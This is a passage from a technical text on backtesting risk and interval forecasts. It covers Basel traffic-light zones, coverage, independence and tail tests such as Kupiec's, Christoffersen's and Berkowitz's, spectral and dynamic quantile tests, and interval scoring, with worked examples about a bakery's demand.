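Until the reform, the multiplier ranged from 3 to 4. Capital now depends on the expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a quantile, but the model is still checked by counting VaR misses. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier and may bar the bank from using its model.

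The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that no single threshold yields both few false alarms and few undetected bad models. The Committee therefore added a middle zone in which the supervisor asks for more information. The document's binomial probabilities imply the following outcomes for banks with different true miss rates.

| True miss rate | Green | Amber | Red |
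|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model almost never lands in the red zone, as the Committee intended. However, a model that misses twice as often as it should stays in the green zone in 44% of years. The guidance states that accepting results in the green zone carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model, which is true for a model that misses 4% or 5% of the time but not for this one.

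False alarms are also more common than the zone's definition suggests. Amber starts at the smallest number of misses for which an accurate model has at least a 95% probability of that many or fewer. That number is five, since the probability of five or fewer is 95.9%. But such a model has five or more misses 10.8% of the time.

The amber multipliers are meant to bring a faulty model back to the 99% standard. Five misses in 250 suggest 98% coverage, and for normal losses the 0.99 quantile is about 13% above the 0.98 quantile, so the multiplier is 1.50 × 1.13 = 1.70. The other amber multipliers are also within 0.02 of the values a normal distribution gives. The increments show little sign of an allowance for fat tails, although the Committee writes that concern about them influenced its choice. For Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the 0.99 quantile is 25% above the 0.98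 quantile.

Under the rule, the bank counts misses separately for its actual trading results and for the results it would have had if its end-of-day positions had stayed unchanged. The larger count decides the zone. Using the larger count raises the false-alarm rate somewhat above 10.8%. A day with missing data counts as a miss. Both sets of results now exclude fees, which inflated the results in Berkowitz and O'Brien's data.

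The limits for individual trading desks are much looser. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 misses at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in a year. A desk with a true miss rate of 5% at the 99% level, five times the promised rate, would stay within the 12-miss limit in 52% of years.

### Using the size of the misses

A count of misses doesn't measure how far losses went beyond the limit or how close other losses came to it. Forecasters who issue a whole distribution, or several quantiles, can use both kinds of information.

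Campbell discusses a simple version, Pearson's Q test, which sorts the outcomes into bands and compares each band's count with its expected value:

Q = sum over bands of (observed − expected)² / expected.

Suppose the bands are the worst 1% of outcomes, the next 4%, the next 5% and the rest. Over 250 days, the expected counts are 2.5, 10, 12.5 and 225. If the actual counts are 5, 17, 17 and 211, the four terms are 2.5, 4.9, 1.6 and 0.9, and Q is 9.9. This is above the threshold of 7.8 for four bands, so the test rejects. Kupiec's test uses only the count of five misses and does not reject.

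Campbell simulated a bank that understates its volatility. If it does so by 10%, its 99% limits miss 1.8% of the time. With one year of data, Kupiec's test detects this in 19% of cases and the Q test in 36%. If the bank understates volatility by 20%, the detection rates rise to 69% and 86%. For limits set by historical simulation, the Q test raised the detection rate only slightly, from 12% to 15%.

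Berkowitz (1999), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, goes further and uses the exact position of each outcome. The steps are:

1. Find the probability that the forecast distribution gave to a value below the actual outcome.
2. Convert this probability into the matching quantile of a standard normal distribution, z.
3. Check whether the z values behave like independent draws from that distribution.

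The bakery's forecast is normal with mean 120 and standard deviation 20, so demand of 181 loaves gives z = 3.05. The conversion works for forecasts of any shape and forecasts that change from day to day.

The tail version of the test concentrates on outcomes beyond a cut-off c, such as 2.33 for the 0.99 quantile. In the form that Ghalanos documents in *BerkowitzTest*, a page of an R software manual, it uses a censored normal likelihood. Days beyond the cut-off enter with their exact z, and all other days enter only as "below c":

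ln L(μ, σ) = sum over z > c of ln[φ((z − μ)/σ)/σ] + sum over z ≤ c of ln Φ((c − μ)/σ).

The test compares the log-likelihood at the best-fitting μ and σ with the log-likelihood at μ = 0 and σ = 1, the values a correct forecast implies. If the forecast is correct, twice the difference should exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster has three misses in 250 days, with z values of 2.5, 3.0 and 4.5. The number of misses is unremarkable, and Kupiec's statistic is 0.1. But under the forecast, the probability of a loss at least as large as the third was about 3 in a million. The tail statistic is about 7.5, so the tail test rejects the forecast.

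Berkowitz's simulations show gains over the count test that vary widely in size. In one, the risk model for a portfolio of three call options assumed that the options' value changed linearly with the share price. With 100 forecasts, the count test at the 99% level never rejected this model in 1,000 simulations, while the tail test rejected it 89% of the time. In another, the pricing model was right except that it ignored changes in volatility. With 250 forecasts, the count test rejected it 6% or 7% of the time and a test on all the z values about 46% of the time, but the tail tests rejected it noticeably less often than the test on all the z values. The first result probably overstates the tail test's usual advantage, since few forecasting errors are as large as pricing an option with a straight line.

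### Spectral tests

Gordy and McNeil (2019), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, put the count of misses and most alternative tests into one framework. Since 2013, American banks have had to report, for each day, the probability that the previous day's forecast assigned to the result. A supervisor can therefore see misses at every quantile level. A spectral test scores each day by summing chosen weights over all the levels that the loss exceeded, then compares the average score with its expected value. If all the weight is on 0.99, the test is the ordinary count of misses at that level.

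With equal weights on the levels 0.985, 0.99 and 0.995, a loss scores one point for each level's quantile it exceeds. The expected score is 0.015 + 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.03 a day, or 22.5 over 750 days, and the 750-day total has a standard deviation of 7.2. A two-sided test at the 5% significance level rejects if the total is above about 36.6 or below about 8.4.

Gordy and McNeil simulated 750 days of losses from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and tested a forecaster who assumed a normal distribution with the right variance. The true miss rate of this forecaster's 99% limit is 1.5%. The table shows how often several tests rejected the forecasts, with either a narrow or a wide window of levels around 0.99.

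| Test | Levels 0.985 to 0.995 | Levels 0.95 to 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of misses at 0.99 | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Equal weight on every level in the window | 33.8% | 6.4% |
| Pearson's test with three levels | 40.3% | 55.5% |
| Test based on Berkowitz's normal model | 44.7% | 57.5% |

By the sample-size reasoning above, a test that only counts misses would need roughly 1,300 days to reach 45% power and 1,900 days to reach 57%. Using the best tail tests here therefore raises power about as much as adding two to five years of data.

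Using more levels can also greatly reduce power, as the 6.4% shows. As with the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier section on tail shape, the normal limits are missed too rarely at the 0.95 level (4.4% of the time instead of 5%) and too often at the 0.995 level (1.0% instead of 0.5%). Averaging over the whole window lets these errors cancel. Pearson's test and the one based on Berkowitz's model avoid this because they measure more than one feature of the tail, so errors in opposite directions add to the evidence against the limits.

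### The objection to testing the whole tail

A whole-tail test may reject a forecast whose 99% quantile is exactly right. Campbell points out that a model built for extreme losses may describe moderate ones badly, and that a test covering both widens the definition of risk beyond what the regulator asked for. In the simulation above, the wide-window tests get part of their power from the 95% limit being too cautious, but that excess caution doesn't harm someone who needs only the 99% limit. Similarly, errors at the 0.95 quantile don't matter to the bakery's forecaster if the order depends only on the 0.995 quantile.

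Gordy and McNeil partly accept this, and advise against choosing weights for power alone. Historical simulation in particular tends to understate the tails, so the most powerful tests of it will usually put heavy weight on very extreme levels, where one or two observations can decide the result. In the worked example of Berkowitz's test, the single loss at z = 4.5 decided it. Gordy and McNeil also note that testing far beyond 0.99 conflicts with the regulator's main purpose of verifying the 99% VaR.

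How much the objection matters depends on the use of the forecast. A bank cares how large its losses are once they pass the limit, and a supervisor who sets capital by expected shortfall depends on the whole tail. For both, a rejection caused by one enormous loss is informative. For a user who sets a single limit, a narrow window around the required level is a reasonable compromise, though the gain is smaller. The checker should choose the levels and weights before seeing the results, because trying several windows and reporting the most convenient one invalidates the error rates.

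These tests also need more than an interval. If a forecaster publishes only an upper and a lower limit, readers can test only the misses. Publishing several quantiles, like the nine in the M5 competition, makes at least Pearson's test possible.

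## Testing whether misses can be predicted

Kupiec's statistic depends only on the number of misses, so five misses in 250 days give 1.96 whether they are scattered over the year or all fall within two weeks. Other tests also use the dates of the misses and what the forecaster knew beforehand.

### A condition on every forecast

Christoffersen asked for more than the right average. For an interval of nominal level 1 − α, the requirement is

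P(miss on day t, given everything known on day t − 1) = α, for every day t.

"Everything known" includes past observations, past misses, the day of the week and the forecast itself. If the condition holds, misses occur like tosses of a biased coin, so earlier misses don't help predict the next one.

The right count of misses is necessary for the probability of a miss to be α every day, because that probability would then also average α, but it is not sufficient. The bakery's fixed interval of ±49 loaves has the right average miss rate, but anyone who notices that a turbulent spell has begun can predict more misses.

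Clustered misses can also do more harm than the same number of scattered ones. Campbell argues that four large losses in a row may be a stronger sign of bad risk management than eight spread evenly, but only the eight would raise a bank's capital multiplier.

### Christoffersen's Markov test

The simplest predictor of a miss today is a miss yesterday. Christoffersen's test sorts every day after the first by whether a miss occurred on that day and on the day before. T01 is the number of misses that followed a day without a miss, and T11 is the number that followed a miss. T00 and T10 count the days without a miss that followed a day without a miss and a day with one, respectively.

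Suppose the five misses in 250 days form three runs, so that two of them directly follow another miss. This gives the following counts.

| | No miss today | Miss today | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No miss yesterday | T00 = 241 | T01 = 3 | p01 = 3/244 = 1.2% |
| Miss yesterday | T10 = 3 | T11 = 2 | p11 = 2/5 = 40% |

The overall miss rate on these 249 days is p = 5/249, or 2.0%. The independence statistic compares the two separate rates with the single overall one:

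LR(independence) = 2 × [T00 ln((1 − p01)/(1 − p)) + T01 ln(p01/p) + T10 ln((1 − p11)/(1 − p)) + T11 ln(p11/p)].

Here the four terms are 1.91, −1.47, −1.47 and 5.98. They add up to 4.95, and the statistic is twice that, 9.9. If misses are independent, the statistic should exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the test rejects independence.

The joint test checks both the miss rate and independence by adding Kupiec's statistic to the independence statistic, which gives 1.96 + 9.9, or about 11.9. This exceeds the 5% threshold, which is 5.99 because the test covers two conditions. The forecaster passes the count test but fails the independence and joint tests.

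The approximate threshold works well in this example. If five misses fell at random on 250 days, they would form three or fewer runs only 0.19% of the time, close to the 0.17% that the chi-square approximation gives. But the result depends on very few events. With one consecutive pair instead of two, the statistic would be 3.2 and the test would not reject.

The joint test can detect dependence between misses less often than the independence test. Campbell simulated a 95% limit that misses 20% of the time after a miss and 4.2% of the time otherwise, which averages 5%. With a year of data, the independence test detected the dependence in 56% of cases and the joint test in 50%, because part of the joint test checks the average miss rate, which is correct here.

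### Clusters without consecutive misses

The Markov test compares each day only with the day before, so it can fail to detect an obvious cluster. If the five misses fall on every other day within nine days, none directly follows another, and the independence statistic is only 0.2.

Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, extends the test to check for a miss on any of the last k days, not just yesterday. The formulas are otherwise the same. With k = 5, the every-other-day example has four misses on the 13 days with a miss in the previous five days and one on the other 232, and the independence statistic rises to 19.9. There is no clear rule for choosing k. With a small k, the test doesn't detect clusters whose misses are further apart, but increasing k excludes more days at the start of the record. Pajhede suggests 5, 10 or 20 trading days.

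The autocorrelation test is another way to cover several days. It calculates the correlation between today's miss indicator (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise) and the indicator k days earlier, for k from 1 to m. The Ljung-Box statistic combines these correlations, r1 to rm:

LB(m) = T(T + 2) × sum over k of rk² / (T − k).

If misses are independent, the Ljung-Box statistic LB(m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. For the every-other-day example, LB(5) is about 250, well above the 5% threshold of 11.1. The test doesn't check the miss rate, so it has to be used together with a count of the misses.

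Some patterns of misses follow the calendar. If the bakery's forecaster ignores that Saturday demand is more variable, an interval that misses 1% of the time overall could have all its misses on Saturdays, at a rate of 7% and at least seven days apart. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, faced the same problem with intraday returns on share-index futures, whose volatility rises and falls at regular times. They found Christoffersen's original test inappropriate for these returns and considered a regression-based test and a modified Markov test instead.

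### The time between misses

If the miss probability is always α, the number of days from one miss to the next follows a geometric distribution, so the gap is d days with probability α(1 − α)^(d − 1). At the 99% level, the gap averages 100 days, and the chance of a miss today is 1% whether the last one was yesterday or a year ago. Clustered misses produce many short gaps and a few very long ones.

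Christoffersen and Pelletier built tests on these gaps in an earlier paper also called *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (2004). One way to set up such a test is to let the chance of a miss d days after the last one be

a × d^(b − 1),

and test whether a = α and b = 1. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.6, the chance is 5% on the day after a miss, 2% after ten days and 0.8% after 100. The stretches before the first miss and after the last are incomplete gaps, which enter the calculation as gaps of at least that length.

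The gap test uses gaps of every length, so it doesn't require choosing k. Campbell reports a setting in which the Markov test identified a bad forecaster 28% of the time and the gap test 46%. But the gap test needs at least two misses, and a correct 99% forecaster has fewer than two in 29% of years.

### The dynamic quantile test

Engle and Manganelli, who devised CAViaR, proposed a regression that can include any predictor. In its basic form it is

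(miss today − α) = c0 + c1 × (miss yesterday − α) + … + ck × (miss k days ago − α) + g × today's forecast + error.

If nothing known beforehand helps to predict a miss, every coefficient is zero. In that case, the test statistic, which is the sum of the squared fitted values divided by α(1 − α), approximately follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients. A checker who suspects a particular weakness can add a variable for it, such as the day of the week or a measure of recent volatility.

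The regression should include the current forecast because misses can be independent of each other and still be predictable. Suppose that each day a forecaster randomly issues either an interval wide enough to contain any outcome, with probability 99%, or an empty interval, with probability 1%. Misses occur at the promised 1% rate and past misses don't help predict the next one, so the count, Markov, autocorrelation and gap tests have no departure to detect. But anyone who sees today's interval knows whether it will miss. Campbell writes that a VaR series must be accurate if its misses are independent and occur at the right rate, but this example shows that the claim is too strong. Milder versions of this problem are common, because any noise in a forecast makes misses more likely on days when the limit happens to be too low.

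Gordy and McNeil extend the same regression to their spectral tests, so it can use the size of past losses as well as the dates of misses.

### Simulated p-values

The chi-square thresholds can be badly wrong when misses are rare. If the dynamic quantile test uses only a constant and yesterday's miss as predictors, five misses in 250 days that include one consecutive pair give a statistic of 19. A statistic that large has a probability below 0.01% under the chi-square distribution, but five misses placed at random on 250 days include at least one consecutive pair 7.8% of the time.

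Berkowitz and colleagues therefore use simulated p-values, a technique they take from Dufour:

1. Simulate thousands of records of length T in which misses are independent and have probability α.
2. Calculate the test statistic for each.
3. Take as the p-value the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one, with ties broken at random.

The simulation works for any record length because, if the forecast is correct, nothing about the sequence of misses has to be estimated. It can generate the misses that a correct forecaster would have.

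### Four trading desks

Berkowitz and colleagues obtained daily profits and losses for four trading desks of a large international bank, along with the bank's 99% VaR forecasts, which it made by historical simulation. The data had 2,930 observations in all. To compare the tests, they fitted a GARCH model to each desk's results, simulated new profits and losses from it, and forecast VaR by historical simulation from the previous 250 days. These forecasts react too slowly to changes in volatility, so a good test should reject them. Their version of the dynamic quantile test used a logit regression, which models outcomes that are either 0 or 1, with whether yesterday was a miss and the current VaR as predictors.

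The middle columns of the table show how often each test rejected a correct forecaster when using the textbook threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate. The last two columns show how often each test rejected historical simulation, averaged over the four desks, after simulated p-values had set the false-alarm rate to 10%.

| Test | False alarms, 250 days | False alarms, 1,000 days | Detection, 250 days | Detection, 1,000 days |
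|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec's count | 12% | 12% | 15% | 5% |
| Markov, joint | 5% | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| Autocorrelation, five lags | 10% | 15% | 23% | 36% |
| Gaps, Weibull version | 11% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Gaps, geometric version | 53% | 12% | 31% | 33% |
| Dynamic quantile | 5% | 7% | 42% | 56% |

The geometric gap test would have rejected a correct forecaster in more than half of all 250-day records, which is the clearest reason to simulate the p-values. The Weibull version treats time as continuous although gaps come in whole days, which probably explains its low detection rate.

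Kupiec's test did worse with more data. Historical simulation keeps adjusting its limit to the last 250 days, so over a long record it misses at about the right rate but at the wrong times. The number of misses then varies less than it would by chance, so the test rejects historical simulation less often than it would reject a correct forecaster.

The dynamic quantile test detected the fault most often for 99% forecasts at every desk and record length. At the third desk, where simulated volatility responded unusually strongly to gains, it detected the fault 33% of the time with 250 days of data, while no other test exceeded 14%. For 95% forecasts, the geometric gap test did better at two desks once the records were long enough. All these simulations use the same faulty forecasting method, so the ranking might change for other faults. Even with four years of data, the best test missed the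 fault in more than 40% of cases.

Berkowitz and colleagues ran eleven tests per desk on the bank's own forecasts, including versions that used a market volatility index or the other desks' VaR as predictors.

| Desk | Days | Expected misses | Observed misses | Tests that rejected at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 873 | 9 | 9 | 0 of 11 |
| 2 | 811 | 8 | 5 | 1 of 11 |
| 3 | 623 | 6 | 1 | 6 of 9 |
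| 4 | 623 | 6 | 4 | 2 of 11 |

They conclude that the VaR models of three of the four desks were inaccurate, but the evidence is not equally strong for each. At the second desk, the only rejection came from the regression on all four desks' VaR, and about one rejection in eleven tests is expected by chance at the 10% level. The third desk's limits were too cautious. The autocorrelation test did not detect this (p = 0.99) because it ignores the miss rate, and the gap tests could not run on a single miss. The evidence of clustering is strongest at the fourth desk, where the autocorrelation test rejected with a p-value of 0.009, although the desk had fewer misses than expected.

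### Later comparisons

The original Markov test was also weak in later simulations. Małecka, using simulated p-values, also found that the gap tests outperformed it on GARCH data. Pajhede tested historical simulation on simulated returns with volatility like that of the Standard & Poor's 500 index. With 1,000 days of data, using a ten-day window roughly doubled the detection rate of Christoffersen's joint test. In another of Pajhede's simulations, the miss probability rose from 1% to 3% for five days after every miss. No test detected this more than half the time with 1,000 days of data.

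Pajhede also measured the joint test's false-alarm rate using the textbook threshold, which is meant to give 5%. For 99% forecasts, the rate was 1.1% with 500 days and 2.6% with 1,000. A threshold this strict also makes the test less likely to detect real problems, which explains part of its weakness.

In simulations with 500 days and changing variance, Lopez found that several kinds of tests were generally better at rejecting models with the wrong tail shape than models with the wrong volatility dynamics. This is a weakness when the tests are used to look for models that react slowly to turbulence.

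In the desk simulations, Christoffersen's joint test rejected historical simulation only 6% to 21% of the time with 500 days of data. Recent papers nonetheless often report a pass as evidence of good forecasts. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (Alswaidan, Jin and Varner, 2026) uses a model that switches between market regimes to forecast VaR for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The forecasts passed the joint test on 572 days that the model had not seen, but poor forecasts would probably have passed too.

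A single pair of misses on consecutive days can also be enough for the independence test to reject a model. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) tests several neural models of the return distribution on 500 days. At the 99% level each had three or four misses where five were expected, but the independence test gave p-values of 0.02 or less. One consecutive pair gives a p-value of 0.009 with three misses and 0.019 with four. The models were tested on the same 500 days, so their rejections may all come from the same pair. The paper describes such clustering as common when models are cautious overall but underestimate volatility during stress. That is a reasonable explanation, though one pair is weak evidence for it.

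### Local coverage

A p-value gives little information about when or how badly the intervals fail. The simplest way to find out is to calculate coverage separately for different parts of the record.

The share of misses over a rolling window, such as the last 250 forecasts, can be recalculated every day and charted to show when coverage fell and for how long. But a long chart contains many windows, and some will look bad by chance. A correct 99% forecaster has a 4% chance of six or more misses in a given year. Over ten years, the chance that at least one calendar year reaches six is 34%, and the chance that some rolling 250-day window does is about two in three. Shorter windows are noisier. In a window of 100 forecasts, a correct forecaster has three or more misses (coverage of 97% or less) 8% of the time.

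Rolling windows are therefore more useful at the 80% level, as in the foundation-model study, where 100 forecasts should produce 20 misses. At 99%, a dip in coverage is a reason to look at what happened in those weeks. To get a p-value for the worst window, a checker has to simulate the whole chart many times and compare the observed worst window with the worst window from each simulation.

Grouping days by volatility is often more informative. The checker sorts the days by forecast spread, or another measure available in advance, splits them into groups and counts the misses in each. If the bakery issues ±49 loaves every day for 500 days, about 50 of them turbulent, the turbulent days should contain all of the roughly five misses. If conditional coverage were correct, the probability of five or more misses in 50 days would be about one in 7,000. The same record would pass Kupiec's test.

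The grouping variable has to be something the forecaster could have known when making the forecast. Sorting days by how much the series then moved puts nearly all the misses in the top group, however good the forecasts are.

The number of groups also has to be small. If a checker divides 1,000 forecasts at the 99% level into five groups of 200, each group has two expected misses. Even if coverage is right everywhere, at least one group will have five or more misses 23% of the time. Detecting a doubled miss rate takes about eight expected misses, so each group would need about 800 forecasts, and five groups would need about 16 years of trading days.

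### A weaker target

One objection to these tests is that they hold forecasters to a standard that, as Barber and colleagues showed, no useful method can guarantee without assumptions about the data. The tests also cannot confirm that a forecaster meets this standard, because each test checks only particular predictors. A forecaster who passes may still have misses that could be predicted from variables the test left out.

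The condition also depends on what the forecaster knows. If the bakery's turbulent days follow a street market whose dates only the organiser knows, the organiser can predict misses that the baker cannot.

We can still test whether intervals have the promised coverage given a short list of facts chosen beforehand. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes most of the conditional tests of VaR since Christoffersen's as closely related checks that use different sets of information. The Markov test uses yesterday's miss, and the dynamic quantile test adds the forecast. A natural minimum is auto-calibration, which uses only the forecast itself. Among all the days on which the forecaster issued a limit of 172 loaves, for example, demand should exceed it as often as promised. The forecaster who issues random empty intervals fails this test because demand always falls outside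 an empty interval.

Some of these weaker targets can be guaranteed. Split conformal prediction, applied separately to calm and turbulent days, gives the nominal average coverage in each group if the errors within that group are exchangeable. At the 99% level, a finite interval requires at least 99 past errors per group, which are easy to collect for calm days but can take years for turbulent ones. The errors within a group may also not be exchangeable, since one turbulent spell may be much worse than another.

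## A worked coverage check, with width taken into account

The trick described earlier, with infinite intervals on 99 days and an empty one on the hundredth, gives exactly 99% coverage, but a bakery could not use those intervals to plan its baking. A coverage check therefore also has to measure width and weigh it against the misses, because any forecaster can improve one by worsening the other.

### The interval score

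The usual tool is the interval score, which Winkler proposed in 1972. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the observation falls outside the interval).

The distance is zero if there is no miss. A lower score is better, although some papers reverse the sign, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) warns.

At the 99% level, 2/α is 200. The bakery's interval of 68 to 172 loaves scores 104 on a day when demand falls inside it. If customers ask for 181 loaves, the score is 104 + 200 × 9 = 1,904.

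The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the two limits' pinball losses. On the day with demand of 181, the pinball loss is 0.995 × 9 = 8.955 for the upper limit and 0.005 × 113 = 0.565 for the lower limit. These add up to 9.52, and 200 × 9.52 = 1,904, the same score as before.

Like the expected pinball loss, the expected score is smallest when each limit is the true quantile, as *Beyond Pinball Loss* derives directly. Narrowing an interval therefore improves the expected score only if the interval was too wide. The table shows this for normal errors with a standard deviation of 20 loaves.

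| Interval | Width | Miss rate | Average penalty for misses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±39 | 78 | 5% | 76 | 154 |
| ±52 | 103 | 1% | 13 | 116 |
| ±70 | 140 | 0.05% | under 1 | 140 |

The score also depends on when the misses happen. Suppose the bakery's standard deviation is 10 loaves on 90% of days and 30 on the rest, and the forecaster knows which kind of day is coming. Every row of the next table has an overall miss rate of 1%.

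| Calm days | Turbulent days | Average width | Miss rate on turbulent days | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±49 | ±49 | 98 | 10% | 124 |
| ±26 | ±77 | 62 | 1% | 69 |
| ±26.5 | ±66 | 61 | 2.8% | 71 |

The intervals in the last row have the smallest average width possible with 99% average coverage. They achieve it by missing more often on turbulent days, when extra coverage adds the most loaves to the width. Someone looking for the narrowest intervals with the right average coverage would choose them, but the interval score is slightly better for the intervals with the right coverage on both kinds of day.

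### How a few misses decide the score

The multiplier 2/α is 200 at the 99% level and 2,000 at the 99.9% level, so a single large miss can outweigh months of narrow intervals. If a rival bakery closes and demand jumps to 200 loaves, the penalty is 200 × 28 = 5,600, as much as the combined width of 54 ordinary intervals. Even for perfect 99% intervals with normal errors, the average score over 500 days has a standard error of about 8 loaves, compared with an expected value of 116. Nearly all of that variation comes from about five misses, and heavy tails would make it larger.

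It helps to compare two forecasters by the difference between their scores on each day, because both face the same extreme days and some of the noise cancels. The largest miss is real and belongs in the result, but recalculating the averages without it shows the reader whether the ranking depends on it.

A lower pinball loss does not guarantee better coverage on a finite record. *Beyond Pinball Loss* proves this by construction. Suppose the bakery's upper limit has exactly the intended 5 misses in 1,000 days, and someone raises the limit on one of those five days to just above that day's demand. The pinball loss falls, but the record now has four misses instead of five. A check should therefore include both the pinball loss and the number of misses.

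### Comparing intervals that differ in both coverage and width

A simulation in Modern Forecasting's *How confident are you?* shows that coverage alone can be misleading. It generated 1,000 seasonal series of 120 observations, held back the last 24 of each, and calculated nominal 95% intervals from four models. The table gives width and interval score relative to the model with the correct form.

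| Model | Coverage | Relative width | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seasonal component | 95.8% | 2.25 | 2.09 |
| Unnecessary trend | 91.0% | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Correct form, estimated parameters | 93.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct form, true parameters | 95.1% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Of the three models with estimated parameters, the one that ignored the seasons came closest to 95% coverage. It probably treated the seasonal swings as noise, which made its intervals wide enough to contain them. The comparison uses ratios because widths and scores are in the units of each series, and averaging loaves with litres would be meaningless. The post shows that 24 held-out observations from one series are far too few to check coverage, since three of the four models covered all 24.

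Here the interval score gives a sensible ranking because the forecasters all aimed at the same two quantiles. Askanazi and colleagues consider the harder case, in which the researcher does not know which quantiles the forecasters used. If two sets of intervals both have correct coverage and independent misses, the usual advice is to choose the narrower set. If one set under-covers, the researcher has to decide how much extra width to accept for better coverage.

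They want a score for this case to have two properties. The narrowest interval with correct coverage should have the best expected score, and the researcher should be able to calculate the score without knowing the true distribution or the quantiles the forecasters chose. None of the popular scores they examined generally has both properties.

One simple score adds a fixed penalty per loaf of width and subtracts 1 for each observation covered, so lower scores are better. With a penalty of 0.005, the bakery's 99% interval scores 103 × 0.005 − 0.99, or about −0.48, on average. This beats an "interval" consisting only of the number 120, which scores about zero. If the standard deviation triples, the correct interval is 309 loaves wide and scores +0.56, so the single number scores better. The score therefore favours a useless forecast when the series is most volatile, which Askanazi and colleagues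 call Casella's paradox.

The interval score avoids that paradox, but its expected value is lowest for a specific pair of quantiles. In one counterexample, most observations lie near zero with a long tail above, and the nominal level is 75%. The shortest interval that covers 75% of outcomes has length 0.13 and an expected score of 0.29. A second interval has length 0.19 and covers only 70%, yet its expected score is 0.26, and lower is better. The second interval is close to the 0.125 and 0.875 quantiles, which minimize the expected score, whereas the shortest interval starts at zero and all the outcomes it misses lie above it.

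Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, for practically relevant classes of distributions, no score has the shortest interval as its unique best forecast. The question remains open for some classes, including mixtures of normal distributions. Brehmer and Gneiting recommend intervals with equal probability in each tail. For these, the interval score is essentially the only choice if the score should treat both sides alike and stay the same when the limits and the observation all shift by the same amount.

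Stating the quantile levels in advance is enough to make extreme intervals comparable. Askanazi and colleagues conclude instead that forecasters might do better to publish whole distributions, which existing scores can rank. A whole distribution contains more information, but it takes the forecaster much more work to produce.

Brehmer and Gneiting warn about count data such as retail sales. Suppose sales are 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four intervals are then valid equal-tailed 80% intervals. Their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%, and all four have an expected interval score of 3. With enough data, a coverage test will therefore reject some correct forecasts of such series, but comparing average scores remains valid.

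### A record of 1,000 forecasts

In this invented example, a forecaster predicts the 0.005 and 0.995 quantiles of the next day's demand for bread each evening for 1,000 days. The two quantiles form a 99% interval. If the forecasts are right, demand should fall below the interval on about 5 days and above it on about 5. It falls below on 7 days and above on 14.

By the binomial calculation used earlier, a correct lower limit has 7 or more misses about 24% of the time, so the lower count is not unusual. A correct upper limit has 14 or more misses about 0.07% of the time, so the upper limit is almost certainly too low, at least on some days.

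Of the 21 misses, 13 fall in the fifth of days with the highest volatility forecasts from the evening before. Those 200 days should have 2 misses. Their miss rate is 6.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5% to 10.9%. The other 800 days have 8 misses, the expected number.

The forecaster therefore needs to widen the intervals more in turbulent periods, especially at the upper end, rather than widen them all by the same amount.

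### Setting up the backtest

The result means little unless each forecast used only information available when it was due. This rule applies to the observations, later revisions to the data, the choice of model, and the volatility measure that defines the groups. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, followed it by estimating their models on American stock returns from 1962 to 1978, freezing them, and evaluating the forecasts on the 4,298 trading days from 1979 to 1995. A forecaster who updates the model every day should also update it every day in the backtest, because backtesting a frozen model would evaluate a different procedure.

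Misses need to be counted separately in each tail. A record with no misses below and 10 above has the expected total, but if both limits were right, all 10 misses would fall on the same side only about one time in 500. In the invented record, a combined count would have shown 21 misses where 10 were expected, but not that the upper limit caused most of the excess.

The earlier advice to choose the quantile levels before seeing any results also applies to the groups and the length of the record. Someone who tests ten independent ways of grouping the days, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent fault in a perfect forecaster. Adding or dropping a few months until the intervals pass can hide a real fault.

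### Misses that arrive together

Daily forecasts that look more than one day ahead overlap. One bad day falls inside ten ten-day totals, so it can cause up to ten misses. If forecasts h days ahead are correct, misses h or more days apart should be independent, but closer ones can be dependent.

Suppose 1,000 overlapping forecasts at the 99% level produce misses in runs of five. The standard deviation of the count is then about 7, instead of the 3.1 it would be if misses were independent. A count of 21, where 10 are expected, would therefore be only about 1.6 standard deviations too high instead of 3.5.

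Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the record into sub-series whose forecasts do not overlap. For ten-day forecasts, there are ten sub-series. Days 1, 11, 21 and so on form the first, and days 2, 12, 22 and so on form the second. The checker tests each at a tenth of the intended false-alarm rate and rejects the forecasts if any sub-series fails. The loss of power is severe at extreme levels, although Diebold and colleagues expect little loss with the very long records common in finance. With 1,000 forecasts, each sub-series has 100 forecasts and one expected miss, and the test rejects only if some sub-series has five or more misses. The checker can instead keep all the forecasts and add the dependence between nearby misses to the variance of the count, as Barendse, Kole and van Dijk (2019) do in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in the Presence of Estimation Error*.

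Pooling many series causes a similar problem. Suppose each of a chain's 50 shops has 1,000 forecasts at the 99% level, so that 500 misses are expected in total. If misses were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of 22, and 570 misses would be strong evidence of under-coverage. But shops tend to miss on the same days. If the correlation between two shops' misses on the same day is only 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The standard deviation is then 41, and 570 misses could be chance. The 50 shops provide about as much information as 14 or 15 independent ones.

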